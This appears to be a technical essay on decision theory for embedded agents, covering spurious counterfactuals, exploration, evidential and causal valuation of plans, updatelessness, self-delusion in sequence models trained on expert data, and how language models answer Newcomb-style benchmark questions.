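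These errors last because they make an act look worse than it is, so the agent never tries it. An agent that overrates an act soon tries it and discovers the error. *Functional Decision Theory* remarks that if someone picks up $1 and leaves $100, she probably has a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. An evidentialist who took the $1 for this reason would find no such stranger. People also have odd beliefs about acts they won't perform. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who thinks she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her belief is absurd but harmless, because taking the $5 really is the worse choice.

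### Performing the act one has ruled out

The programmer Vladimir Nesov proposed "playing chicken with the universe" as a repair for proof-searching agents. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't perform some act. If it can, it performs that act immediately.

Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) explains why this works for an agent that can consult an oracle about which sentences have proofs. Suppose the agent could prove "if I take the 10, I get 0". From the world's code it can also prove "if I take the 10, I get 10". Together these prove that it doesn't take the 10. But the rule would then make it take the 10, so the proof system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, the spurious proof can't exist. Slepnev's agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, provided the predictor works by running the agent's program.

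Benson-Tilsen shows that, for a class of simple agents that know their search order, only an equivalent strategy guarantees that the agent chooses the best act. The agent must start by looking, for each act, for a proof that the act brings the highest possible payoff. Any spurious belief would then make an act look too good, so the agent would perform an act it had proved it would not perform.

He still finds the repair unsatisfying, because the agent is deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to probabilities, because making the agent immediately perform any act it assigns probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

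### Trying acts at random

A learning agent can get evidence about acts it would not otherwise perform by occasionally choosing at random. Suppose the agent with acts A and B chooses at random in 1% of its decisions, picking each act half of those times. If it gets 10 when it tries B, the value it assigns to B rises to about 6.7, and it starts choosing B. Exploring in only 0.5% of decisions would not be enough, because too many of the cases in which it does B would still be malfunctions.

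Exploration is dangerous when an act might be disastrous. It also works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, the agent could treat exploring as a separate situation and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. They suggest a rule that if the agent is too sure it will take an action, it takes a different one.

Even then, the agent learns only what happens when it performs an act unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read her source code. If she steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think it worth punishing. She would learn from the experiment that stealing benefits her, but nobody would hire a guard who stole routinely.

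*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a version of this problem that resembles Newcomb's. The agent gets the bill it takes, plus a large bonus if a predictor with the same beliefs as the agent expects it to take the 5. Suppose the bonus is 100. An agent that reliably takes the 5 gets 105. When it tries the 10 at random, the predictor still expects the 5, so the agent gets 110. The agent therefore learns to take the 10, the predictor comes to expect that, and the agent ends up with 10.

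An agent that explores is in effect running a randomised trial on itself. In Newcomb's problem, such a trial measures the probabilities that causal decision theory uses, so an evidentialist who learns about her acts this way will two-box against a predictor that can't foresee her experiments. She avoids the spurious belief about the $10 but doesn't get the million.

### Never ruling anything out

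Everitt and colleagues instead require the agent's model to be "action-positive", which means that every action has a probability above zero in every hidden state and after every possible history. They explain that the agent couldn't deliberate about an action with zero probability. They admit that this makes the model inaccurate, because their agents follow deterministic policies and have no real chance of doing anything else.

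If the malfunction counts as a hidden state, this condition forbids a self-model that attributes B only to malfunctions. But the probability of choosing B deliberately can still be too small to change the agent's choice. If it is 0.0001, B is worth about −8.2 and the agent still chooses A. In the online discussion of the logical inductor, a commenter proposed guaranteeing each act a minimum probability in the market. The reply was that the misleading trader loses money only if the agent sometimes performs the act, whatever probability the market assigns to it.

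Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, state a similar condition for agents that spread their credence over many "universes", which are hypotheses about both the agent and its surroundings. The condition, which they call a "grain of uncertainty", is that every possible history must have a probability above zero. This is easy to satisfy by including one universe in which everything happens at random.

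But suppose every other universe rules out B. Conditional on the agent doing B, all its credence moves to the random universe, so the value of B is the average payoff there. If payoffs of −10, 5 and 10 are equally likely, B is worth about 1.7, and the agent chooses A. The value of B is well defined, but it doesn't depend on what B would bring about. A richer set of hypotheses could give a better answer, but the condition doesn't require one.

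Learning won't necessarily help either. In Meulemans and colleagues' theory, the agent's self-model comes to match its actual policy, provided the agent gives some weight to the true universe among its hypotheses. This guarantees accurate predictions along the history the agent lives through, but the agent may never deliberately choose B in that history.

### Conditional probabilities without a ratio

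In reply to Levi, Rabinowicz suggested treating conditional credences as basic, which also avoids the 0/0. Eve could then be certain that she will take both boxes and still have a credence of 0.99 that the opaque box is full, given that she takes only that one. She would value taking only the opaque box at $990,000 and would do so, and her certainty would be mistaken.

It is hard to say what these credences should be when the act has probability zero. The usual rules of probability allow Eve to be certain that the box is empty, given that she takes only that box. The rules also don't help when an agent is nearly certain which act it will choose. In the example with malfunctions, B has a probability of 0.001, so the ratio is defined and the conditional credence has to equal it.

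For an agent that knows its own code, the supposition may be logically impossible as well as improbable. *Functional Decision Theory* acknowledges that probabilities conditional on false logical sentences still have no formal definition. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions counterpossibles in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, which discusses handling them with graphical models and with proof search.

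### Knowing less about oneself

Since the problem comes from self-knowledge, one solution might be to limit what the agent can know or infer about itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences that refer to their own beliefs. Löb's theorem follows from three assumptions that these logics share: the agent believes every theorem, believes B whenever it believes both A and "if A then B", and believes that it holds each of its beliefs. The paper proposes two weaker logics in which the theorem does not follow.

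An agent with such a logic can't draw some conclusions about itself that an outside observer could draw easily. This may make it vulnerable to what others tell it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a good predictor could announce its forecast and so restore the self-knowledge that the designer had removed. If more than one forecast would come true once announced, the predictor can control the agent by choosing which one to announce. The agent's best protection is to choose in advance how it will respond to each announcement.

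Weaker logics also don't help the agent that keeps choosing A, because it never proved anything about its own program. It learned its self-model from an accurate record of its behaviour.

### Does the causal agent escape?

CDT weights the hidden states by P(s) instead of P(s | a), so it doesn't divide by P(a), and an act can have a causal value even when P(a) is zero. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a causal theorist called Carl who is told that he takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has struck him. He takes the $100 anyway, because taking it doesn't attract cosmic rays, which shows that the claim was wrong.

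Carl would also choose B in the repeated case. Suppose a malfunction is equally bad whichever act the agent performs. Its probability stays at 0.001, so the causal value of B is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98, and the causal value of A is about 4.99.

But this calculation uses the fact that B is worth 10 when nothing goes wrong, and the agent has never done B without a malfunction. It got −10 every time, which fits the hypothesis that B itself causes the loss just as well. A causal agent that adopted this hypothesis would value B at −10 and keep choosing A, so its experience would never contradict the hypothesis. To correct this mistake, it would need knowledge from another source, such as a theory of how the machine works, or it would have to explore.

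Everitt and colleagues note that the do-operator is defined only once someone has specified a causal graph. *Functional Decision Theory* does not explain how an agent should construct one and refers to Pearl's work instead. In practice, current predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions, which is partly why Meulemans and colleagues base their agents on evidential reasoning.

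With the two bills, the intervention seems trivial, since one just sets the agent's output to 10 and the world pays 10. The right intervention is less clear in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, where the world runs the agent's program once to fill the box and again to see which boxes the agent takes. Taking both boxes looks better if one changes only the second output, but taking one box looks better if one changes both. The code does not determine which of these changes counts as intervening on the agent's act. Demski and Garrabrant observe that dividing the world into an agent and everything else "is most of the work", and a causal agent that takes the $10 relies on someone having already made that division.

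## Choices spread over time

Most of the agents discussed so far make a single choice. An evidentialist who expects to make several has to decide how much of her own behavior to count as evidence. She can update her beliefs about the world on her next act alone, or on her whole plan, including what she would do in situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues describe the first as updating on "what I do next" and the second as updating on "the kind of agent I am".

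In their model, an agent alternately acts and receives a percept (an observation that carries a payoff) for a fixed number of steps. A hidden state, such as an infection, can influence both what she observes and what she does. Her model of the world includes probabilities for her own future acts. A policy π gives her act for every possible history of acts and percepts.

### Three ways to value a plan

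Suppose that the history so far is h, and that the agent is about to perform act a and then follow π. The value of doing so is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | …) × (u(e) + V(h, a, e)),

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e, u(e) is the payoff that comes with e, and the last term is the value of continuing from there. The theories differ in the probability they use for e:

- Action-evidential: P(e | h, a)
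- Policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, and all later acts conform to π)
- Causal: P(e | h, do(a))

The agent works backwards from the last step. Her policy must be time consistent, which means that after every history she picks the act with the highest value at that point. She therefore can't adopt a plan that she would want to abandon partway through.

A causal theorist could also try to evaluate her whole policy by intervening on all her future acts at once. Everitt and colleagues prove that this would make no difference, because an act set by intervention carries no information about the hidden state, and tomorrow's act can't influence what the agent observes today. CDT therefore has only one extension to choices over time, while EDT has two. Agents that follow any of the three treat their past acts as evidence. For example, a causal theorist who petted a kitten yesterday will think today that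 she is more likely to have the parasite.

The causal value also depends on what the modeler includes in the hidden state, which the theory does not specify. The modeler can remove the hidden state and treat its effects as ordinary randomness in the environment, without changing the probability of any act or percept. Both evidential agents then behave as before, but the causal agent agrees with the action-evidential one. Everitt and colleagues say it is an open question how to decide what belongs in the hidden state.

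### The doctor's fee

The two evidential agents choose differently in a longer version of the kitten case. The agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 units and cures any infection. If she stays away and is healthy, she will certainly meet a kitten. If she stays away and is infected, she meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill at once. As before, half of all people are infected, illness is worth −10 and petting a kitten +1, and 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people pet a kitten if they meet one.

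Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone if they met it, so they only have to choose between seeing the doctor, which is worth −4, and staying away from the doctor and not petting the kitten.

For the action-evidential agent, staying away is no evidence of infection. She expects to fall ill at once with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 2/5 and to meet a kitten with probability 3/5. If she meets one and leaves it alone, her chance of being infected is only 1/21. Staying away is worth

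(2/5) × (−10) + (3/5) × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.3,

so she sees the doctor.

The policy-evidential agent takes her plan not to pet the kitten into account before she has met one. Everitt and colleagues calculate that, given this plan, her chance of falling ill at once is 10/31 instead of 2/5. Staying away is then worth

(10/31) × (−10) + (21/31) × (−10/21) = −110/31, or about −3.5,

and she keeps her money.

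The causal agent sees the doctor, though she would pet a kitten if she met one. The paper gives no figures for her, but staying away is worth −4.4 to her under its probabilities.

### An act that makes no difference

The evidential agents disagree because of a detail in the calculation. Everitt and colleagues condition on a plan by adding up the probabilities of all the courses of events in which the agent follows it. When no kitten appears, the agent in their model still chooses between "yes" and "no", although there is nothing to pet and she is ill either way. Their calculation gives each answer a probability of 1/2, but the plan requires "no", so half of the cases in which she falls ill at once don't count as following it.

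The last column below is recalculated on the alternative assumption that an agent with nothing to pet is certain not to pet anything. It is not a result from the paper.

| If she stays away | "No" has probability 1/2 when there is no kitten | "No" has probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, no kitten | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Infected, leaves a kitten alone | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Healthy, leaves a kitten alone | 0.40 | 0.40 |
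| Chance of infection, given the plan | 11/31 | 21/41 |
| Value of staying away | −110/31 (about −3.5) | −210/41 (about −5.1) |

With the corrected figure, the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor too. Her plan not to pet a kitten is now even very slight evidence that she is infected, because infected people seldom meet a kitten and so have few chances to break the plan.

This happens because the formula conditions on what the agent actually does, and an agent who never meets a kitten follows a plan of not petting kittens regardless of what she would have done with one. But when Everitt and colleagues explain the case in words, they appeal to her disposition not to pet a kitten if she met one. Conditioning on that disposition requires a separate variable in the model, like the one for an agent's decision rule in the causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues. Suppose that 20% of infected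 people and 80% of healthy people are disposed to leave kittens alone. Given that disposition, her chance of infection is 0.2, and staying away is worth −2. She would then skip the doctor after all, and by a wider margin than in the paper.

Conditioning on conforming acts can distort an agent's beliefs even when there is no hidden state. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.5, and an agent's self-model says she remembers her umbrella on only 20% of wet days and never carries it on dry ones. She plans to carry it exactly when it rains. Wet days on which she follows this plan have a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and dry days on which she follows it have a probability of 0.5. Conditioning on her following the plan therefore lowers her probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.1/0.6, or 1/6, even though the plan has no effect on the weather.

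Everitt and colleagues consider whether an agent could make rain less likely by planning improbable acts for rainy days. They answer that most such plans are not time consistent, because the improbable act would usually not be the best one once it rained. But a plan to carry an umbrella in the rain is time consistent, because that is the best thing to do when it rains. If the agent conditioned on her disposition, she would avoid the mistake of thinking that her plan makes rain less likely, as long as her disposition has nothing to do with the weather.

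An evidentialist may have a simpler reason to see the doctor, given the earlier reply about impulse and calculation. If her plan is no evidence about the parasite, skipping the doctor is worth −5 if she would leave the kitten alone and −4.4 if she would pet it, so seeing the doctor is worth the fee.

### Looking into the box

Newcomb's problem also changes when the agent has an earlier choice. Everitt and colleagues let her look into the opaque box, at no cost, before she decides how many boxes to take. Looking tells the predictor nothing, and the error rate is 0.01. These are the values in dollars:

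| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

An agent could also look and take one box only if it is full, or only if it is empty. Both policies are worth 500,500 under all three theories.

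The causal agent takes both boxes whatever she sees, so she doesn't care whether she looks. The evidential agents refuse to look. For the policy-evidential agent, looking and taking one box would be just as good as not looking, but she can't expect to carry out that plan, because once she has seen what is in the box, taking both is worth $1,000 more.

By these figures, the action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking, and the policy-evidential agent up to $979,000. The action-evidential agent thinks that if she looks, she has an even chance of finding a full box. But she can predict that she would take both boxes after looking, and so could a good predictor. Her estimate of $501,000 for looking is too high because she leaves out this prediction about herself.

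### Is free information ever harmful?

Refusing to look seems to conflict with a well-known theorem. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who follows Savage's theory never lowers her expected utility by making a free observation before she chooses. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of this result in the 1920s.

The proof is that someone who observes first can choose the best act for each possible result, while someone who doesn't must choose one act for all of them. Suppose that a bet on a horse wins or loses $1, and that a tipster recommends the horse half of the time. It wins 80% of the time when he recommends it and 30% when he doesn't. Betting without listening to him is worth 10 cents on average, while betting only when he recommends the horse is worth 30 cents. Even a worthless tip would do no harm, because the bettor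 could ignore it.

Skyrms says the proof assumes that making the observation does not change the thing observed. This assumption fails in an Abbott and Costello film where Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry. The proof also assumes the agent is certain that she will revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act.

The proof also gives the states the same weights for every act, but EDT does not. Once the evidentialist has looked into the opaque box, her act is no longer evidence about its contents, and she loses her reason to take only one box. In Skyrms' version, the experimenter warns her that the predictions are just as accurate for people who look. She refuses to look, because looking would lead her to take both boxes, and that would be a sign that the opaque box is empty. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds for CDT if the observation is free and tells the agent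 only which state she is in.

Skyrms also uses this result against Jeffrey's requirement that choices be ratifiable. An agent who checks whether an act is ratifiable is gathering information about her own decision, and doing so may be irrational under EDT. If more thought would lead her to take two boxes instead of one, she would rather stop thinking. Skyrms concludes that one can't consistently add the requirement to EDT's rule of choosing the act with the highest value. Huttegger's evidentialist, who keeps deliberating until her act is no longer evidence, faces the same objection.

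The evidentialist can question the theorem itself. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false" and says its proof depends on a formulation of decision theory like Savage's. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now* (2017), give a counterexample without a predictor. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A quick glance tells you only that the hand is pointing in its true direction or one of the two next to it. For 60 cents each, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the hand's direction is odd-numbered and another that pays $1 if it is even-numbered.

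If you don't look, each bet has an even chance of winning, so you buy neither. If you look and the hand is at 53, you think it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. If the hand is at an even number, you buy the bet on odd and lose. You know this in advance, so you should not look. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers may dispute this description of what a glance tells you, but they point out that a platitude should not depend on whether it is correct.

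The example shows that the theorem needs defending even for agents who aren't evidentialists. It helps less with Newcomb's box, because the glance at the clock is misleading, while a look into the box shows the agent what it really contains. Ahmed and Salow's positive advice is more relevant. They say that an agent should make her act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only as a way of doing this. The evidentialist would take both boxes whatever she saw, so this advice gives her no reason to look.

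### Paying for a contract

A causal theorist never pays to avoid information of this kind, but she may pay to restrict her own later choices. In another variant by Everitt and colleagues, the agent can spend $300,000 on a contract that makes her pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. She signs it before the predictor fills the box, so he will predict that she takes only one.

With the contract, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 − $300,000 = $700,000, and taking both is worth $699,000. The causal agent signs because without the contract she would take both boxes, which she values at $501,000. Both kinds of evidentialist refuse because they would take one box anyway and expect $990,000. If someone offered the contract after the prediction, the causal agent would refuse it too, since it could no longer affect what is in the box.

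Her figure of $501,000 is based on an even chance that the box is full. A causal agent who correctly predicts her own choice expects only about $11,000 without the contract, so she would pay up to $989,000 for it.

### The termite letter

An evidentialist can also want to bind herself, as in the case of the homeowner with the letter about termites. *Functional Decision Theory* calls this case "XOR blackmail", after the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". The predictor writes only to owners who have no termites and will pay him, or who have termites and will not pay, so EDT tells her to pay once the letter has arrived.

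Paying looks worse if she evaluates it as a policy before any letter arrives. Suppose that 10% of houses have termites, and compare 1,000 owners who would pay with 1,000 who would refuse:

| | Who gets the letter | Average loss among those who get it | Average loss among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | The 900 without termites | $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Would refuse | The 100 with termites | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

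Both groups have the same number of infested houses, so being willing to pay is no evidence about termites. It only determines which owners receive the predictor's letter. Payers lose $900 more on average and get nothing for it. But among the owners who receive the letter, every payer has a sound house and every refuser has an infested one. Statisticians call this selection bias, where two unrelated facts become correlated among people chosen on the basis of both.

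If she were offered the chance in advance, the evidentialist would therefore spend up to $900 to make sure she would refuse. Without such an offer she will pay, and she can predict this. She is in a similar position to the causal buyer who gave a seller 20 cents on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale. Her position is better in one respect, because she has since learned something about her house from a letter, whereas the buyer learned nothing new between Monday and Tuesday.

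Being policy-evidential in Everitt and colleagues' sense would not help her. Such an agent evaluates her whole future policy but still conditions on the history so far, which now includes the letter. Paying is then the best act, and a time-consistent policy has to include it.

### Choosing policies in advance

MacDermott and colleagues explain that to act as she would have committed herself to act, an agent must choose a decision rule instead of a single act and stop conditioning on what she has observed. They call this property updatelessness and define an updateless version of EDT, which chooses the rule with the best expected result conditional on the agent having that rule. In the case of the letter, an agent who follows this version compares the two averages in the last column of the table and refuses to pay.

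Updateless and functional decision theorists argue that an agent who would benefit from a commitment should act as if she had made it. When both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, an agent who follows ordinary EDT or CDT expects about $11,000. An agent who has committed to leaving the thousand dollars behind whenever she sees the million expects $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent who behaves this way without having made a commitment does just as well.

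*Functional Decision Theory* makes the same point with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. If the traveller follows either EDT or CDT, she will keep her money once she is safely in the city. She knows this in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay and is very likely to die there. A functional decision theorist would pay, so she usually gets the ride.

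The same paper argues that planning ahead for every such case is impractical, since commitments take foresight and often cost money, as the $300,000 contract did. It also calls it alarming that an evidentialist would pay for a blindfold in front of the transparent boxes. An agent who always acts as she would have committed herself to act has no reason to avoid information, because she can carry out the same policy after seeing what is in the boxes.

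### Answers from the evidentialist

Under Ahmed's rule, an agent should do what she most wants to learn that she will do, which depends on what she knows now. An evidentialist who follows this rule can say that the averages over all homeowners were relevant before the letter came, but that she should now compare only the homeowners who have received it. Among them, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. She gave the same kind of answer about the transparent boxes.

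The evidentialist can add that wishing she had made a commitment doesn't mean she made one. If she can see the million, she can take the other thousand as well, and leaving it would mean giving up money for the sake of a prediction that has already turned out in her favour. *Functional Decision Theory* acknowledges the appeal of this argument, but replies that in 99 cases out of 100, a person inclined to reason that way will find the box empty. The evidentialist accepts that figure, but says she can see that hers is the one case in 100 where the box is full.

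This position is consistent, but it loses the evidentialist money in the letter case. A person who sees two full boxes and takes both is at least lucky to find them full. Anyone who can predict the evidentialist well can write to her whenever her house is sound and collect $1,000. Each time, she will agree that the letter did nothing for the house and that a policy of refusing to pay would have made her richer.

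Updatelessness also has drawbacks. An updateless agent must decide how much of what she knows to set aside, and it is not obvious which earlier standpoint should govern her choice now. For a causal theorist, the best policy depends on which earlier moment she imagines choosing from, as in the case of the predictor with the DNA sample. Cooper and colleagues avoid this dependence by judging policies evidentially, so that a policy counts as evidence about the prediction even when the agent adopts it too late to cause the prediction.

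An updateless evidentialist does not necessarily pet the kitten either. If a disposition to leave kittens alone is more common among healthy people, then from any earlier standpoint having it is evidence that she does not have the parasite, so she still prefers to have it. Functional decision theory recommends petting, because the infection does not depend on what her decision procedure recommends. This answer requires distinguishing what depends on her procedure from what is merely correlated with it. MacDermott and colleagues object that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would learn this distinction from observation and experiment. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities and seems to give different advice only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

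## Sequence models that read their own outputs as evidence

Some AI systems, such as sequence models, learn only ordinary conditional probabilities. A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, which are called the context. Language models do this with text. A designer can also train a sequence model on records of an expert's alternating actions and observations, then have it replace the expert by performing whatever action it predicts. Each action it takes is added to the context, where nothing distinguishes it from an action the expert took. Meulemans and colleagues base their evidential agents on models of this kind, which predict the agent's actions as well as its observations.

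Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how such a model can draw false conclusions from its own behaviour.

### A box picked at random

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In these records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

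When the model has to act, it gives each box a probability of 1/2 and picks one at random, say box 1. It then applies Bayes' theorem to its own pick:

P(prize in 1 | pick 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

It is now certain of winning, and it would have been just as certain after picking box 2. Its real chance is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and correct it by treating the pick as an intervention, which is no evidence of where the prize is:

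P(prize in 1 | do(pick 1)) = P(prize in 1) = 1/2.

The records alone can't show which calculation is right. Suppose the expert had picked a box first and an assistant had then put the prize in it. The records would look the same, but picking box 1 would now cause the prize to be put there, and both calculations would give 1. Ortega and colleagues therefore stress that working out what an intervention would do requires knowing the causal structure.

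### Losses that count as encouragement

The second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model then plays twenty rounds without knowing which machine is best. In three runs, the model conditioned on its past choices. It settled on a wrong machine in two of them, and in one of those two it played the same bad machine nineteen times. In three other runs, the model treated its past choices as interventions and was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

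The model keeps playing a machine after losing because it treats its own choices as evidence, as if the expert had made them. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is a third as likely if machine 3 is the best as it is otherwise, but the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best. A model that conditions on its own choice multiplies these two factors, which doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best. The probability rises from 1/5 to 1/3 after one loss, and to 1/2 after a second. A model that treats its choice as an intervention uses only the loss, so its probability falls from 1/5 to 1/13 after the first loss.

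The size of the error depends on where the model gets most of its evidence. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) finds that conditioning matches the expert only when the expert's choices are noisier than the environment. When the expert is reliable and the environment is noisy, the model infers the hidden facts largely from its own past actions.

Language models may make the same mistake with text. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the guess is in the context, it looks as if it came from a writer who knew, and the model continues as if it were fact. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the rest of the context is informative, but they warn that if such text is included in the next model's training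 set, that model will learn the delusion as data.

### Learning that one is guessing

Their remedy is a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model picks a box, and the pick enters its memory. The expert, who can see where the prize is, then reveals which box he would have opened, and the model is penalized for having given that box a low probability. Its own pick doesn't affect the penalty. Since its picks carry no information about the prize during training, the model learns to infer nothing from them.

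This requires an expert who is present throughout. If the designer has only recordings, training fails as soon as the model picks a different box than the expert did, because the recording doesn't show what would have followed. A second recording that starts with the model's pick can't reliably supply the missing part, since it may come from a game where the prize is in a different box. More data doesn't help, and Ortega and colleagues left the problem open. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still lists these delusions among the known difficulties of learning from recorded demonstrations.

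Douglas and colleagues did without the expert by letting a small model play and then retraining it on its own games. In each game, the player tries to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five vary. The model first trained on games played by experts who knew the whole code, so the padlock always opened once they had flipped the switches they needed. The model therefore learned to predict success after its own guesses too. Retraining on its own games, with the failures labelled, reduced the gap between its predictions and the true chances of success from 1.39 to 0.18, where zero is a perfect match. The model's rate of finding the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because learning that it was guessing didn't tell it the code.

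### A fault in the theory or in the self-model?

A causal theorist can use this as a case against EDT, arguing that the deluded model goes wrong by conditioning on its act, as EDT requires, and that the do-operator corrects the error. If a pick costs 60 and the prize is worth 100, the expected value of a pick is 40 under conditioning and −10 under intervention. An agent that used the first figure would play every time and lose 10 per pick on average. A seller of these boxes would therefore make money from that agent, as Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller did from causal agents.

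But the records support only the claim that if *the expert* picks box 1, the prize is there. The deluded model wrongly applies this claim to its own pick. An evidentialist who knows that her pick came from a random number generator gives the prize a probability of 1/2 of being in box 1, given that she picks it, without needing the do-operator. Her reasoning is like that of the woman with the kitten, who realised that the infection statistics described people who acted on impulse. If w is her probability that the pick came from someone who knew where the prize was, her probability of winning is w + (1 − w)/2. The model's error is in effect to set w to 1.

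The padlock experiment supports this second reading. Retraining gave the model no causal graph, and it still predicted by conditioning on everything in its context. The only change was that the training data now included the model's own guesses, and most of the delusion went away.

The two diagnoses lead to different advice if a predictor that is right 90% of the time has put the prize in the box it expected the model to pick. A model with an accurate record of its own games will expect to win 90% of them, so it will pay the 60 and gain 30 on average. Ortega and colleagues' formula still gives 1/2, because it discards everything the pick reveals about the past, so an agent that used it would turn the game down. Treating one's own acts as interventions therefore corrects a false self-model but also throws away sound evidence. It still protects a model that has no accurate self-model yet, provided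 someone supplies the causal structure.

### Expecting to play badly

The self-model can also be wrong about future acts. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues describe, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half of the time, and anything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random. For these players, starting with a diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winning games start with a heart. When someone asks the model to continue a winning game, it therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet if it had started with a diamond, it would have chosen two more and won.

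Like the model, the scholar with the book review let a forecast of her later conduct lower the value of accepting, but she based it on her own record rather than that of worse players. Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually corrects this. Under Douglas and colleagues' rule, the odds of a diamond in the first round rise from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. They prove that this process always approaches an optimal policy if the original players gave every act some probability in every situation. Retraining can't lead the model to choose an act that never occurs in the data, a limitation it shares with the agent that never chose the $10. When a small model moved first in tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

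### What language models answer

Large language models are trained on much of the literature on Newcomb's problem, so one can ask them about it directly. But a model's stated theory, its answers to puzzles and its choices when there is something to gain may all differ.

Most of the evidence about models' answers comes from DTBench, a dataset that Oesterheld and co-authors published in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions in it. Of these, 407 test capability and have a correct answer, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes one about whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask. The other 130 concern attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy that will choose later without seeing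 one's choice. These have no correct answer, and the scoring records only which theory an answer agrees with.

According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, the 2024 study found that models that scored higher on the capability questions and on general tests were more likely to take one box. Human specialists lean toward taking both boxes. The post's suggested explanations include the models' training texts, the preferences of the people who rate their answers, and the possibility that one-boxing is correct. The correlation alone doesn't show which of these is right. Confusion about the problems is an unlikely explanation for the best current models, since Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the capability questions correctly.

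In the informal test, all seven models took one box in Newcomb's problem. When asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes, one model declined to answer, and the other four stayed with one. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, EDT also recommends switching, because one box is now worth about $991 and two are worth about $1,010, although the post suggests that the models that switched were not reasoning from principle. EDT would favor staying with one box only if the predictor were right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok 4 worked out roughly these expected values and still took one box.

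All the models that answered a question about the smoking lesion said they would smoke. The post concludes that the models come closest to functional decision theory. However, an evidentialist who accepts the tickle defence gives the same answers to both problems, so these problems don't distinguish between the theories. The author also used one prompt per problem and was logged in to personal accounts for two of the models.

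Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 also covers decision theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the card, reports that Emery Cooper checked the DTBench questions and thinks some of them make the model's EDT score artificially low. One question asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her learning program will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal theorist. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That counts as a causal answer, but it may only reflect the model's view of an assistant's duties. Cooper found 16 questions of this sort among those where Opus departed at least partly from the EDT answer.

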